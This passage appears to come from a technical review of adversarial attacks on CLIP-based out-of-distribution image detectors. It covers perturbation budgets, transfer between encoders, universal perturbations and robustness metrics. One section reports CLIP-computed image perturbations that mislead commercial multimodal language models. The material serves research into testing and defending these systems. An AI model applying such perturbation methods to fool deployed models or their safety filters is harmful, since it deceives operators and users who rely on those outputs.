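After the same conversion, the highest softmax probability shifts by 3.1 standard deviations and the Mahalanobis distance by 3.2, which is practically the same. The Mahalanobis detector ends up with a higher AUROC because it starts with a wider gap. The relative Mahalanobis distance shifts by only 1.9, so it seems more resistant to the attack. On the house numbers, an easier task with a wider initial gap, the plain Mahalanobis scores shift by 4.1, which more than offsets that gap.

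### How far the comparison with CLIP goes

Fort calls CLIP by far the least robust technique in the study. That seems right for these four detectors at this budget, despite the small sample. AUROC is the share of ID images that score higher than a perturbed image, averaged over the 128 perturbed images. These shares lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation is at most 0.5, and the standard error of the average is at most 0.5/√128, or 4.4 percentage points. The gap of more than 17 points between CLIP and the softmax detector is too large to be due to sampling error. The 7-point gap between the near and far tasks for the Mahalanobis distance could well be due to sampling error, and Fort presents it only as weak evidence.

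The experiment does not isolate the cause of CLIP's poor result, because CLIP and the ViT detectors differed in several ways. The ViT had been trained on CIFAR-100 images, unlike CLIP, but only CLIP was given the names of the OOD classes. The scores also differed, since CLIP's was the difference between two best matches, while the ViT detectors used a probability and two distances. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and so could the architecture, as Fort does not state which version of CLIP the experiment used. Testing whether training on image–text pairs makes a detector fragile would require using the same type of score for both models, for example by computing Mahalanobis distances from CLIP's own image embeddings and attacking those.

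Fort also attacked only OOD images in the AUROC tests. The crab example shows that perturbing an ID image can fool at least one detector, but there is no measured AUROC for CLIP with perturbed ID images.

The figures probably understate the damage in one respect, because the attack stops when its largest change reaches 1/255, after only about 13 steps. An attack that projects the perturbation back into that budget could run for hundreds of steps and keep adjusting it. But the perturbed values are fractions of 1/255, which an ordinary image file would round to the nearest multiple of 1/255. Fort reports no test after rounding, so the result applies to an attacker who can feed numbers straight into the network, but may not hold for one who has to upload a file.

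### Two partial remedies, neither tried on CLIP

Averaging the scores of two detectors made the attack less effective. Fort combined ViT-L/16 with a hybrid of a convolutional network and a transformer, both fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 and using 224 × 224 pixel inputs, and attacked the average directly. With the Mahalanobis distance, the two models fell to 56.14% and 54.94% on their own, while their average fell to 68.67%. With the relative distance, the figures were 69.82%, 68.53% and 78.64%.

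In the last of these results, the paper gives the ensemble's loss as 9.05 points, but the AUROC fell from 97.69% to 78.64%, a loss of 19.05 points. The single models lost 27 to 29 points, so the ensemble removed about a third of the loss, not the two thirds implied by the printed figure. The ensemble's 68.67% is 12.5 points higher than the score of the better of its two members at the same resolution. It is 27 points higher than the 41.33% that the Mahalanobis detector scored at 384 × 384, but that comparison mixes resolutions.

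The other remedy was to restrict the attacker to the original resolution. CIFAR images measure 32 × 32 pixels, and the main experiment enlarged them to 384 × 384 before the attack, which gave the attacker 442,368 values to change. When Fort perturbed the small image and enlarged it afterwards, the attacker had only 3,072 values to change. At 1/255, the Mahalanobis detector then had an AUROC of 93.11% instead of 41.33%, and the relative distance had 90.13% instead of 71.84%. This test used 32 perturbed images, which is enough to establish a difference of 52 points but too few to tell whether the relative distance really loses its advantage at low resolution.

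This is the largest protective effect in the paper, though it is hard to use. Photographs normally arrive at a resolution at least as high as the network's input, so the attacker has all of those values to work with unless the system shrinks the image first and accepts the loss of detail. The effect matters more for reading other results, since the same detector under the same stated budget looks either almost untouched or worse than chance. (The reason lies in how many small changes can add up, a matter for the next section.)

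Both remedies were measured on the fine-tuned image models. Fort applied neither to CLIP, whose scores moved furthest.

### What a fair test requires

Later in 2022, in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues re-examined existing defences for OOD detectors. None of the detectors they tested uses CLIP, but their criticisms apply to any adversarial test of an OOD detector. Most earlier evaluations had allowed only small perturbations, perturbed only in-distribution or only out-of-distribution images, or attacked the wrong part of the system.

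Evaluations that attacked the wrong component usually targeted the classifier instead of the detector. OSAD's designers, for example, had tested their defence only against attacks that change the class label. Azizmalayeri and colleagues repeated that attack and found that it cut classification accuracy to 41.9% but left the detector's AUROC at 81.3%, close to its clean value of 82.7%. When they followed the gradient of the detection score instead, accuracy stayed at 77.7% and AUROC dropped to 54.4%. Withstanding an attack on class labels is therefore very weak evidence that a detector is robust.

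Their results for a fine-tuned ViT show why both groups of images need testing. The figures are average AUROCs over eight OOD collections, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and a budget of 8/255.

| Score | Clean | ID attacked | OOD attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 87.9% | 26.9% | 12.9% | 0.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 95.1% | 5.3% | 27.9% | 0.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 91.5% | 36.5% | 36.1% | 3.7% |

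When the OOD images are attacked, the scores rank as Fort found, with the relative Mahalanobis distance first and the softmax probability last. When the ID images are attacked, the plain Mahalanobis distance ranks last by a wide margin. Fort's ranking of the plain Mahalanobis distance above the softmax probability therefore applies only to attacks on OOD images, and it would mislead someone mainly worried about a system that rejects stop signs as OOD.

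The table can also be used to check the Gaussian model. For the softmax probability, the attack on ID images amounts to a shift of 2.5 standard deviations, and the attack on OOD images to a shift of 3.3. If the two shifts add up, the AUROC with both groups attacked should be 0.2%, which is what Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured. For the relative distance, the model predicts 1.9%, and the measured value is 3.7%. The agreement is good for such a crude model, but nobody has checked the model on CLIP's scores.

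Attacking ID and OOD images at once is a severe test, so a "worse than chance" result under it needs careful interpretation. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested ALOE, the defence that Chen and colleagues proposed, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and the softmax probability as the score. They measured 66.4% with only ID images attacked and 53.8% with only OOD images attacked, both above chance, but 28.7% with both attacked. They note that the double attack in effect doubles the budget, and in an appendix they call it more reasonable in practice to perturb one group at a time. That seems right to me, since real attackers normally want one particular error.

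 The most informative report gives all three figures and names the one on which its conclusion rests.

Results from the double attack are now common. In *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, Mirzaei and Mathis (2024) use one rule to push every ID image towards rejection and every OOD image towards acceptance over 1,000 steps. At 8/255, none of the earlier methods they tested stayed above 50%, whether the ID data was CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. This result isn't directly comparable with Fort's "below 10%", because Fort's attacker altered only one group of images and had an eighth of the perturbation budget.

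The attack also has to be strong enough that strengthening it further barely changes the result. Azizmalayeri and colleagues raised the number of steps until AUROC levelled off. This took 10 steps for two older defences but 50 for their own, so a 10-step test would have overstated their defence's robustness. They then tried AutoAttack, a standard sequence of four different attacks, and their defence's AUROC with both groups attacked fell only from 69.3% to 68.8%. This suggests that the simpler attack had already caused most of the possible damage.

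The right perturbation budget depends on the claim. Azizmalayeri and colleagues object to budgets as small as 1/255 because a defence can seem robust at that level but fail at 8/255, where the images still look the same to a person. Someone trying to show that a detector is fragile has reason to use a small budget, because success at 1/255 is more striking. Fort's tiny budget therefore strengthens the finding about CLIP, but it would weaken a claim that the relative Mahalanobis distance is safe. In either case, readers also need to know the resolution at which the attacker works to interpret the budget.

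### Another meaning of "robust"

Some papers use a different definition of adversarial robustness for OOD detection. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) perturb ID images to fool the classifier and test whether the detector flags them as abnormal. If the classifier labels a perturbed beagle a boxer, they want the detector to flag the image, whereas under the definition used so far the detector should accept it.

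The same result can be good under one definition and bad under the other. Lorenz and colleagues tested 16 detectors, none of them based on CLIP. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier and a budget of 4/255, the highest softmax probability separated clean images from PGD-perturbed ones with an AUROC of 4.1%. PGD had made the classifier very confident in a wrong label, so the perturbed images nearly always scored higher than the clean ones. The score therefore fails completely at catching attacks, but it causes no false rejections when used to decide whether an image shows a known class. The Mahalanobis distance reached 99.95% on the same images, which is near-perfect in their test but would be a very bad result for a system that must keep accepting stop signs.

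Flagging images with unusually high confidence does not work across attacks, even though it could exploit an AUROC of 4.1%. Against the one-step fast gradient sign method, the same score had an AUROC of 70.5%, which means that the perturbed images tended to have lower confidence than the clean ones. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC fell to 52.9% against that method and to 49.2% against DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that flips the label.

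Lorenz and colleagues also propose adding to the definition that an attack should change which regions of the image the classifier relies on, as shown by a heat map. Their own data make this criterion doubtful, because DeepFool changed the label every time but left the heat map almost unchanged for many images.

Their four-level roadmap for testing is more useful. The first level replaces the one-step method with strong attacks such as PGD, which fooled a CIFAR-10 classifier 99.9% of the time, compared with 59% for the one-step method. The second uses realistic datasets such as ImageNet, the third adds explicit countermeasures, and the fourth adds adaptive attacks and perturbations that make OOD images look ID. Fort's experiment belongs to the fourth level. Lorenz and colleagues consider the first level the minimum for every new detector and do not think surviving adaptive attacks should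 be the ultimate goal of OOD detection. But making OOD images look ID is the most relevant attack on a detector meant to keep unknown inputs out, and the roadmap leaves it until last.

CLIP has since been used to detect attacks in this second sense. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) compares images with text prompts to find perturbed inputs to other classifiers. Its method is least reliable at detecting DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner attacks, both of which favour small changes. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, attack CLIP's own class predictions with budgets of roughly 8/255 to 10/255. They measure how well the highest softmax value over the class names, which has the same form as MCM, separates clean from perturbed images. With the ViT-B/16 encoder and PGD, the AUROC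 was 99.4% on Tiny-ImageNet, 90.0% on CIFAR-10 and 67.4% on STL-10.

These figures show that the attack changes the score, often drastically, but not in which direction, because Vashagh and Razavi-Far do not state whether they flag low values or high ones. If the perturbed images score low, an MCM detector would reject many pictures of known classes, and if they score high, it would accept them with the wrong label.

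The same paper shows why it is useful to test a detector with an adaptive attack. Its proposed detector summarises an image's similarities to 70 general prompts in 43 numbers and feeds them to a small trained network. On CIFAR-10, it detected PGD images with an AUROC of 98.9% when the attacker ignored the detector. In a separate comparison where the attacker took the detector into account, the AUROC was 82.4%.

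### Newer evidence at 1/255

In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2025) attacked the class predictions of CLIP ViT-B/32 at 1/255, which changes each pixel value by at most one brightness step. This is the closest recent result to Fort's budget. On Oxford-Pet, the dataset behind the near-perfect clean detection results described earlier, PGD cut breed classification accuracy from 87.4% to 0.6%.

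Lu and colleagues also found that CLIP was frequently more certain of these wrong answers than of its answers on the clean originals. This happened on CIFAR-10 and several other datasets. A detector that relies on confidence would then tend to accept the perturbed image and pass on the wrong label.

This supports the view that a 1/255 perturbation gives an attacker a great deal of control over CLIP's similarities, but it does not replicate Fort's experiment. Lu and colleagues perturbed ID images to change the labels CLIP assigned them. An attacker who wants the truck accepted has to start from an image that matches none of the names well and raise its best match further above the rest. Lu and colleagues found that confidence can rise under attack, which makes this plausible for MCM, but they did not measure it.

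Fort's score is closer to NegLabel, since both compare inside names with outside ones. But Fort's detector had ten outside names, while NegLabel has 10,000, some of which may describe a truck very well. Moving the truck's embedding away from all of those words and towards "beagle" could take a larger perturbation, or it could be no harder if one direction in the embedding space achieves both. No published work appears to have attacked MCM or NegLabel scores directly with perturbations this small, so Fort's 128 images remain the main direct evidence on how far a CLIP detection score can move.

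## Can an attacker succeed without knowing the model or its list of classes?

Fort's attacker had the model's parameters and the names of all its classes. Inkawhich and colleagues measured how far an attacker with almost none of that knowledge can move MCM scores. Their first attack uses no class names and makes the detector reject an ID image. Their second starts from random noise and uses a single class name to produce an image that the detector accepts.

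### Guessing the encoder

Training a model like CLIP is expensive, so most developers download a finished encoder from a platform such as Hugging Face. Inkawhich and colleagues assume that the developer leaves the encoder unchanged and uses it either zero-shot or with a small trained classifier on top. An attacker can therefore compute the perturbation on a popular encoder. Even if the target uses a different one, the perturbation may transfer, because the popular encoders resemble each other. In June 2023 most of them were standard vision transformers (ViTs) from OpenAI or LAION, a non-profit that trains open versions of CLIP.

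Downloads are still very concentrated. In its spring overview, Hugging Face (2026) reports that the top 200 of its more than two million models account for 49.6% of all downloads. Among zero-shot image classifiers, Hugging Face lists 28.8 million downloads for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and 398,000 for LAION's larger ViT-H/14. Downloads are only a rough guide to which encoders deployed detectors use.

### Pushing an image away from where it started

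Let f(x) be the features that the image encoder computes for an image x. The first attack, called Away From Start, looks for a perturbation δ within the budget that minimises

cos(f(x + δ), f(x))

This formula does not depend on the task. The features come from just before CLIP's final projection into the space shared with text, so the attack also works on image encoders that have no paired text encoder.

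The named classes occupy only a small part of the feature space, so an image that moves far enough will probably end up near none of them, though a beagle could drift towards "boxer" and keep a high score. Moving in an arbitrary direction is also an inefficient way to lower MCM. The beagle photograph has cosines of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20 to the three breed names. If its embedding turns by an angle θ in a direction unrelated to any of them, all three cosines shrink by a factor of cos θ. Cutting the beagle's lead from 0.10 to the truck's 0.02 requires cos θ = 0.2, a turn of 78 degrees. An attacker who knows the names could turn the embedding directly away from "beagle" and lower that cosine to 0.22 in about five degrees. If the other two cosines stayed at 0.20, the lead would also fall to 0.02.

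To first order, a perturbation δ changes another model's score S by δ · ∇S(x), so it transfers only to the extent that it aligns with that model's gradient. Inkawhich and colleagues therefore use several known techniques to keep the search from overfitting to one encoder. They average the gradient over successive steps, randomly resize the image in about half of the steps, and in some experiments attack several encoders at once. Resizing probably also helps the search start. An unaltered image has a cosine similarity of 1 with itself, the maximum, so the gradient there is zero and a search without randomness would have no direction to follow.

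### Here a high AUROC means a strong attack

For Away From Start, Inkawhich and colleagues compute AUROC between clean and attacked ID images, with no OOD images involved. A high AUROC here means a strong attack, whereas in most of the results so far it meant a good detector. An attack with no effect gives 50%, and one that pushes every score below all the clean ones gives 100%.

The second measure is the false negative rate (FNR95), the share of attacked ID images that the detector rejects at the threshold where it accepts 95% of clean ones. Without an attack, it is 5%. The threshold stays fixed under attack, as it would in a deployed detector. The third measure is classification accuracy on the attacked images, where a lower value means a stronger attack.

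### Results on eight CLIP encoders

The study uses four ID tasks from the original MCM paper: Oxford-Pet, Food101 (dishes), and subsets of ImageNet with 20 and 100 classes. It tests eight CLIP encoders (six ViTs and two large ConvNeXt networks). Before the attack, all eight detect OOD images well on Oxford-Pet, with AUROCs between 98.2% and 99.9% on each of the four usual OOD datasets. Inkawhich and colleagues perturbed every ID test image with a budget of 16/255 and 20 steps, then ran all the encoders on the perturbed images. Their transfer figures are averages over the encoders that the attack did not use.

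The table shows the share of attacked ID images that the detector rejected. The ensemble combines LAION's ViT-B/32 and ViT-H/14 with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone.

| Task | White-box, ViT-H/14 | Transfer from ViT-H/14 | Transfer from the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-Pet | 98.7% | 89.8% | 96.8% |
| Food101 | 98.9% | 91.3% | 97.4% |
| ImageNet-20 | 99.3% | 76.8% | 91.5% |
| ImageNet-100 | 85.3% | 54.5% | 68.1% |

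An attacker who guesses the wrong model can still succeed. On Oxford-Pet, ConvNeXt-XXL rejected 90.7% of photographs whose perturbations were computed on a ViT, which has a different architecture. The success rate depends heavily on the source model, though. Perturbations from OpenAI's ViT-L/14 led the other encoders to reject only 53.3% of the pet photographs on average. LAION's ViT-H/14 was the most reliable single source, which Inkawhich and colleagues tentatively attribute to its size.

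The ensemble's advantage is smaller than it appears in the table, because the ensemble's average leaves out LAION's ViT-B/32, one of the harder targets. Over the same six targets, ViT-H/14 alone reaches 91.3% on Oxford-Pet, the two CLIP encoders together reach 96.2%, and all three encoders reach 96.8%. Adding DINOv2 helps most on ImageNet-20, where it raises the rate from 87.7% to 91.5%.

Some transfer attacks succeed more often than white-box ones. On Oxford-Pet, perturbations computed on LAION's ViT-B/32 got 69.3% of the images rejected by that encoder and 84.2% by the others. Attacking OpenAI's ViT-L/14 directly gave 93.5%, while using perturbations computed on ViT-H/14 gave 96.0%. On ImageNet-20, the direct attack was better, at 97.2% against 88.4%. Transfer probably does better in some cases because the attack maximises the image's distance from its starting point, rather than the fall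 in its MCM score. On the encoder used to compute it, the perturbation can move an image past the empty region and close to a wrong class name. An attack that followed the gradient of the MCM score should do more damage, so the white-box figures are not a worst case.

When the attack fails to get an image rejected, the model may still mislabel it. In a white-box attack on OpenAI's ViT-B/32 with ImageNet-100, accuracy fell to 0.5%, but the detector rejected only 51.0% of the images. It accepted the other 49%, nearly all with a wrong label.

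Inkawhich and colleagues also used a tool that searches for text matching an image's embedding to describe the attacked images. It described a salamander as a "painting of a cat" and a train as a "bunch of luggage". More often, the description kept the subject but changed its texture, as with hamburgers described as "fractals", or became vaguer, as with a hamburger described as a sandwich. Some of these descriptions resemble the negative labels that NegLabel adds, so the attack might also lower NegLabel's score, but the study tested only MCM on the zero-shot models.

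### Smaller budgets and random noise

The budget of 16/255 is large compared with the 1/255 at which Fort measured CLIP's collapse. To test smaller changes, Inkawhich and colleagues used the ensemble of two LAION encoders to perturb pet photographs at progressively lower budgets. Against ViT-H/14, one of the two encoders, about half the budget was often enough to match the effect of 16/255 on encoders outside the ensemble. Of those outside encoders, the ViT was vulnerable at smaller budgets than the convolutional network. At 8/255, the attack still did severe damage to all three targets.

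The attack looks much weaker at 4/255. A two-dimensional map of the ImageNet-20 features shows the attacked images still mixed with the clean ones at that budget. The attacked images form a separate cluster starting at 8/255 in the white-box case and 16/255 in the black-box case. Such maps distort distances and do not show the detection score. Still, the contrast with Fort's result at 1/255 is what one would expect if an attacker without class names has to move the embedding much further.

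As a control, the study added uniform random noise of up to 16/255 to the same photographs, which barely changed accuracy or detection. This comparison slightly favors the attack, which can change every pixel value by the full 16/255, while uniform noise has a typical size of about 9/255 (16/255 divided by √3). But that factor of at most 1.7 cannot explain the difference in results, since the attack was still highly effective at 8/255.

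### Encoders trained without CLIP's method

The perturbations also transferred to encoders outside the CLIP family. Inkawhich and colleagues tested DINOv2 and SWAG, which was trained on weak labels. Neither encoder compares images with class names, so the researchers kept the encoders fixed and used the labelled pet photographs to add a simple classifier. This was either a linear classifier or a nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a vote among the most similar training images. The detection score was the highest class probability.

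The table gives the share of attacked in-distribution images that were rejected. All sources are black-box here because the targets are larger versions of the DINOv2 and SWAG encoders used to compute the perturbations.

| Target | From two CLIP encoders | From a smaller encoder of the target's own type | From all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, linear | 79.2% | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| DINOv2, nearest neighbours | 47.8% | 57.8% | 65.5% |
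| SWAG, linear | 91.5% | 83.9% | 91.6% |
| SWAG, nearest neighbours | 76.7% | 58.1% | 76.9% |

Perturbations made with either of the two CLIP encoders worked better against SWAG than those made with SWAG's own smaller version. Transfer is not uniform, however, and perturbations made with SWAG caused DINOv2 to reject only 45.9% of the images when it used a linear classifier and 14.4% when it used nearest neighbours.

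The nearest-neighbour classifier is vulnerable to the attack despite its lower figures. Perturbations from the two CLIP encoders reduced DINOv2's accuracy to similar levels, 41.0% with nearest neighbours and 38.1% with the linear classifier. A nearest-neighbour classifier's score measures agreement among the neighbours, so an attacked image still scores high and passes if its neighbours agree on a wrong breed.

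### From random noise to an accepted image

The second attack aims for acceptance. If z(x) is the image embedding in CLIP's shared space and t the embedding of "this is a photo of a" followed by the chosen class name, the attack maximises

cos(z(x + δ), t) − λ · cos(z(x + δ), z(x))

The first term pulls the image towards the class name. The second, with a weight λ of 0.25, pushes the image away from its starting point. Inkawhich and colleagues include the second term because it had improved transfer in earlier work. The attacker needs one class name from the list but no example images.

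The starting image x is random noise, with each pixel value drawn uniformly from the full range. After 500 steps, the images have some visible structure but look nothing like photographs. The researchers generated 1,000 of them, spread evenly over the target classes, using LAION's ViT-B/32 and ViT-H/14. ViT-H/14 was the white-box target and OpenAI's ViT-L/14 the black-box target. AUROC now compares clean ID images with these generated images, so a low value means a strong attack.

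| Task and setting | Accepted by the detector | Labelled as the chosen class | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-Pet, white-box | 100% | 100% | 0.2% |
| Oxford-Pet, black-box | 69.4% | 77.8% | 79.6% |
| ImageNet-20, white-box | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| ImageNet-20, black-box | 82.6% | 94.0% | 71.6% |

In the white-box case, the images made from noise score higher than nearly every real pet photograph. In the black-box case, they usually score lower than real photographs (the AUROCs are above 50%), but most still score above a threshold set low enough to accept 95% of real photographs.

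The transfer results of Inkawhich and colleagues show that an attacker can cause real photographs to be falsely rejected, but they cover false acceptance only for garbage inputs made from noise. They do not show that a small change can get a photograph of a truck accepted as a pet. That attack would have to overcome the evidence of a real object while leaving it recognisable, whereas an attacker who starts from noise has no picture to preserve. A person would see at once that something was wrong with an image made from noise, so the noise attack matters for systems that process images without anyone looking at them. Inkawhich and colleagues leave natural starting images to future work, and expect success to depend on how the starting image relates to the target class.

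### When the encoder does not stay unchanged

Later work has tested the assumption that developers leave the encoder unchanged. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same objective as Away From Start, with a maximum change of 8/255 and a fixed image quality that corresponds to a typical change of about 2.5/255. They saved the attacked images as ordinary files and reloaded them before testing, so their test included the rounding that Fort's left out. Their attack also used no class names, and it reduced CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on a standard ImageNet test from 56% to 0.03%.

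They then computed perturbations on public encoders and tried them on versions fine-tuned for ImageNet. Fine-tuning all the parameters made the attack much less effective. For DINOv2, accuracy on attacked images was 0.2% with the public encoder and 92.4% with the fully fine-tuned one. It was only 10.4% with LoRA, a popular method that trains only small added matrices, so a developer who adapts an encoder this way is almost as exposed as one who changes nothing. Full fine-tuning helps against perturbations computed on the public version, but it gives up the convenience of the zero-shot approach, and an attacker who obtains the fine-tuned weights can still attack them directly.

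Pulfer and colleagues also found far less transfer between different encoders than the 2023 study had. Transfer was rare and inconsistent, even between sizes of the same model. Two plausible reasons are that their perturbations were smaller and that their attack did not use the random resizing or the ensembles. They note that resizing or flipping an image weakens their attack. They also tested transfer only between image encoders trained without text. They measured classification and segmentation, so their results do not show how transfer would affect a detection score at this budget.

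In studies of fake-image detectors, whether an attack transfers also depends on what the source and target share. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark of AI-generated image detectors, found that perturbations computed on one CLIP-based detector fooled the other CLIP-based ones at least 77.6% of the time. However, perturbations computed on any single detector left at least one detector of another type almost unaffected. In *Backbone is All You Need* (2026), DINOv2 largely resisted perturbations from other encoders, in contrast to the 79.2% of rejections that CLIP perturbations caused in 2023. The tasks and attacks differ too much to say which result is typical of DINOv2.

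An attacker with several encoders may also succeed more often than average transfer rates suggest. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) tested 60 detectors against each other at 8/255. The average success rate was 7% with one attack method and 20% with another. Choosing the most effective source and method for each image raised it to 64%, even without sources that shared the target's architecture or its full training data. This is an upper estimate, because an attacker would need some feedback from the target to make the best choice each time. These three studies measured scores for "real" against "fake", which is a different decision from whether an image belongs to a named class.

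### One perturbation for every image

Away From Start computes a new perturbation for each photograph. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) used the same objective to find a single perturbation that works on any image, with a perturbation budget of 12/255. They search using a pool of up to 64 CLIP encoders. To reduce computation, they use only a few encoders at each step, mostly those that the current perturbation fools least.

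Huang and colleagues tested the perturbation on nine CLIP encoders outside the pool. Averaged over eight datasets, the relative loss of accuracy was 48% with one source encoder and 76% with the pool of 64. On ImageNet it was 63% with the full pool, so an encoder with 70% accuracy would fall to about 26%. They published a collection of these perturbations, so an attacker could download one and add it to any image without computing a gradient. They measured class predictions, retrieval and image descriptions, but not OOD scores. Since the perturbation pushes embeddings away from their starting points, it would probably lower MCM scores as well, and testing this would take little computation.

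### What the class list is worth

In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), the attacker knows the full list of classes but not the target model. The attacker computes a single perturbation on one public CLIP encoder, LAION's ViT-B/32, to make other models assign a chosen label to any image. The objective has much the same form as MCM, a softmax over cosines with the target name and the other names, but it compares the change in the image embedding with the difference between text embeddings.

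At the default budget of 32/255, ImageNet classifiers gave the chosen label to 69.7% of the images on average. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was 96.3% at 32/255 and 71.1% at 16/255. Even at 16/255, ten volunteers familiar with adversarial attacks judged the perturbation invisible in only 64.5% of the images.

When Xu and colleagues used only the target name and left out the other class names, success against ResNet classifiers on ImageNet fell from 77.6% to 20.4%. But replacing the names with loose paraphrases, such as "jet-powered aircraft" for "airplane", lowered success by less than five percentage points. An attacker who can guess roughly what a system recognises would therefore do nearly as well without its actual list.

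They measured class predictions, but a wrong label alone does not get an image past a detector. In one of their examples, an ImageNet classifier labelled a clean photograph "squirrel monkey" with 79% probability. After the attack at 16/255, it labelled the image "hen" with only 35% probability. A detector that relies on the highest probability might well reject the attacked image.

### Closed models and the missing measurement

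CLIP encoders have also become the standard tools for attacking commercial models whose weights are secret. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) covers seven attacks that aim to make a multimodal language model describe a different picture from the one a person sees, and lists OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 among the source models of all seven. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) computes its perturbations on three CLIP encoders and two other models. By a strict criterion, its attack succeeded 54.3% of the time against GPT-4o and 17.7% against the newer GPT-5.4.

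These attacks still work on newer models. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), a new attack succeeded 66.7% of the time on average against three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. An earlier attack, whose source models usually include three CLIP encoders, reached 45.2% on the same five models. These rates come from comparing the models' answers with the attacker's target. The studies did not test whether a detector would have accepted the images.

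*HALO* (2025) measures OOD detection under transferred attacks, but on detectors trained for CIFAR, not on CLIP. It transferred perturbations in both directions between its own detector and ATD, a defence proposed by Azizmalayeri and colleagues. The transferred attacks lowered AUROC moderately, and much less than attacks computed on the target detector itself. Both detectors were built to withstand attacks, and they don't share a public encoder, so the weak transfer between them gives no reason to expect weak transfer between two unmodified versions of CLIP.

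## Why does a score that withstands random noise fail under a chosen perturbation?

Random noise pushes each pixel value up or down by chance, so most of its effects on the score cancel, whereas an attacker chooses every direction so that the effects add up. With 150,528 pixel values to choose, an attack can change the score several hundred times as much as noise of the same size. CLIP-based detection can therefore be resilient to image noise, as Lee and colleagues describe it, even though an attack limited to 1/255 per pixel value reversed the ranking of Fort's CLIP detector.

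### What ordinary noise does to the scores

Lee and colleagues tested their score with outside phrases, using the ViT-B/16 encoder. They corrupted both ID and OOD images with noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse) and blur (defocus, motion and Gaussian) at increasing strengths. They report that AUROC stays stable or declines gently for most corruptions. Impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, causes the most visible drop, though they call it moderate.

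The scores look more fragile in *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, whose tests corrupted only the ID images. These images came from ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet photographs with 19 types of artificial damage, at the mildest of its five strengths. The table gives the average AUROC over the four usual OOD collections. EOE, the paper's own method, adds outside words suggested by a language model.

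| Damage to the ID images | Highest cosine | MCM | EOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 90.8% | 93.0% |
| Brightness | 81.0% | 88.3% | 91.4% |
| JPEG compression | 80.2% | 86.5% | 90.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 78.2% | 82.7% | 88.3% |
| Impulse noise | 73.4% | 77.6% | 83.0% |
| Defocus blur | 79.8% | 75.2% | 83.6% |
| Zoom blur | 81.7% | 68.2% | 78.7% |

Gaussian noise raised MCM's FPR95 from 42.8% to 71.3%, so MCM does not seem resilient to it. The studies' different designs probably explain much of their disagreement. If noise lowers every image's score by a similar amount, corrupting both ID and OOD images preserves their order, while corrupting only the ID images lowers their scores into the OOD range. The scoring methods also differ, since Lee and colleagues used outside phrases and MCM does not.

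Blur affects MCM much more than it affects the highest cosine. MCM at temperature 1 depends on how far the highest cosine exceeds the average across class names, so a blurred photo of a beagle can keep a fairly high cosine with "beagle" and still get a lower MCM score if its cosines with the other names rise. This may explain the difference, but the published AUROC figures cannot confirm it.

Even so, this damage is small compared with an attack's. The mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has a standard deviation of 0.08 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 20/255. Under the Gaussian model used earlier to convert AUROC into a score shift, this noise moves MCM's ID scores by about 0.55 standard deviations. Fort's attack moved CLIP's OOD scores by at least 4.1 standard deviations while changing no pixel value by more than 1/255. The comparison is rough because the tasks and scores differ, but the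 attack shifted the scores more than seven times as far with changes about a twentieth of the size.

### Why wording matters more than noise

Lee and colleagues found detection much more sensitive to the text. They replaced class names with synonyms, paraphrased the prompts and changed the sentence structure, while keeping the outside phrases fixed. AUROC tended to fall more when the new prompts' embeddings were further from the originals (correlation about −0.42). Distance therefore accounts for only about 18% of the variation (0.42 squared), and the rest depends on the direction in which the embeddings moved or on other features of the wording.

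Rewording a prompt moves a text embedding that is used to score every image. If the embedding for "beagle" moves away from the embeddings of beagle photographs, the scores of all those photographs fall together. Pixel noise instead affects each photograph separately, and its effects partly cancel within each photograph.

Lee and colleagues conclude that these detectors are vulnerable to changes in text but robust to changes in images. Their experiments support this only for accidental changes, because they ran no adversarial attacks on either text or images. In most deployments, the operator writes the class names and outsiders supply the images, so a deliberate attack is more likely to target the images.

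### Adding up many small effects

Suppose each of 10,000 pixel values can raise or lower a score by one unit. If a coin toss decides each direction, the score typically changes by about 100 units, because random ups and downs mostly cancel. An attacker who chooses every direction can change it by 10,000.

The same calculation works for a real score. Let g be the gradient of the score with respect to the pixel values and δ the perturbation. For small changes,

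S(x + δ) − S(x) ≈ Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

The fast gradient sign step, δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ), maximises this sum. Every term is then positive, and the total is

ε · Σᵢ |gᵢ| = ε‖g‖₁

where ‖g‖₁ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values. Now let random noise set each δᵢ to +ε or −ε with equal probability. The average change is zero, and its standard deviation is

ε · √(Σᵢ gᵢ²) = ε‖g‖₂

The attacker's advantage over noise of the same size is therefore ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this ratio is at most √n for n pixel values, and it reaches √n when all entries of g have the same absolute value.

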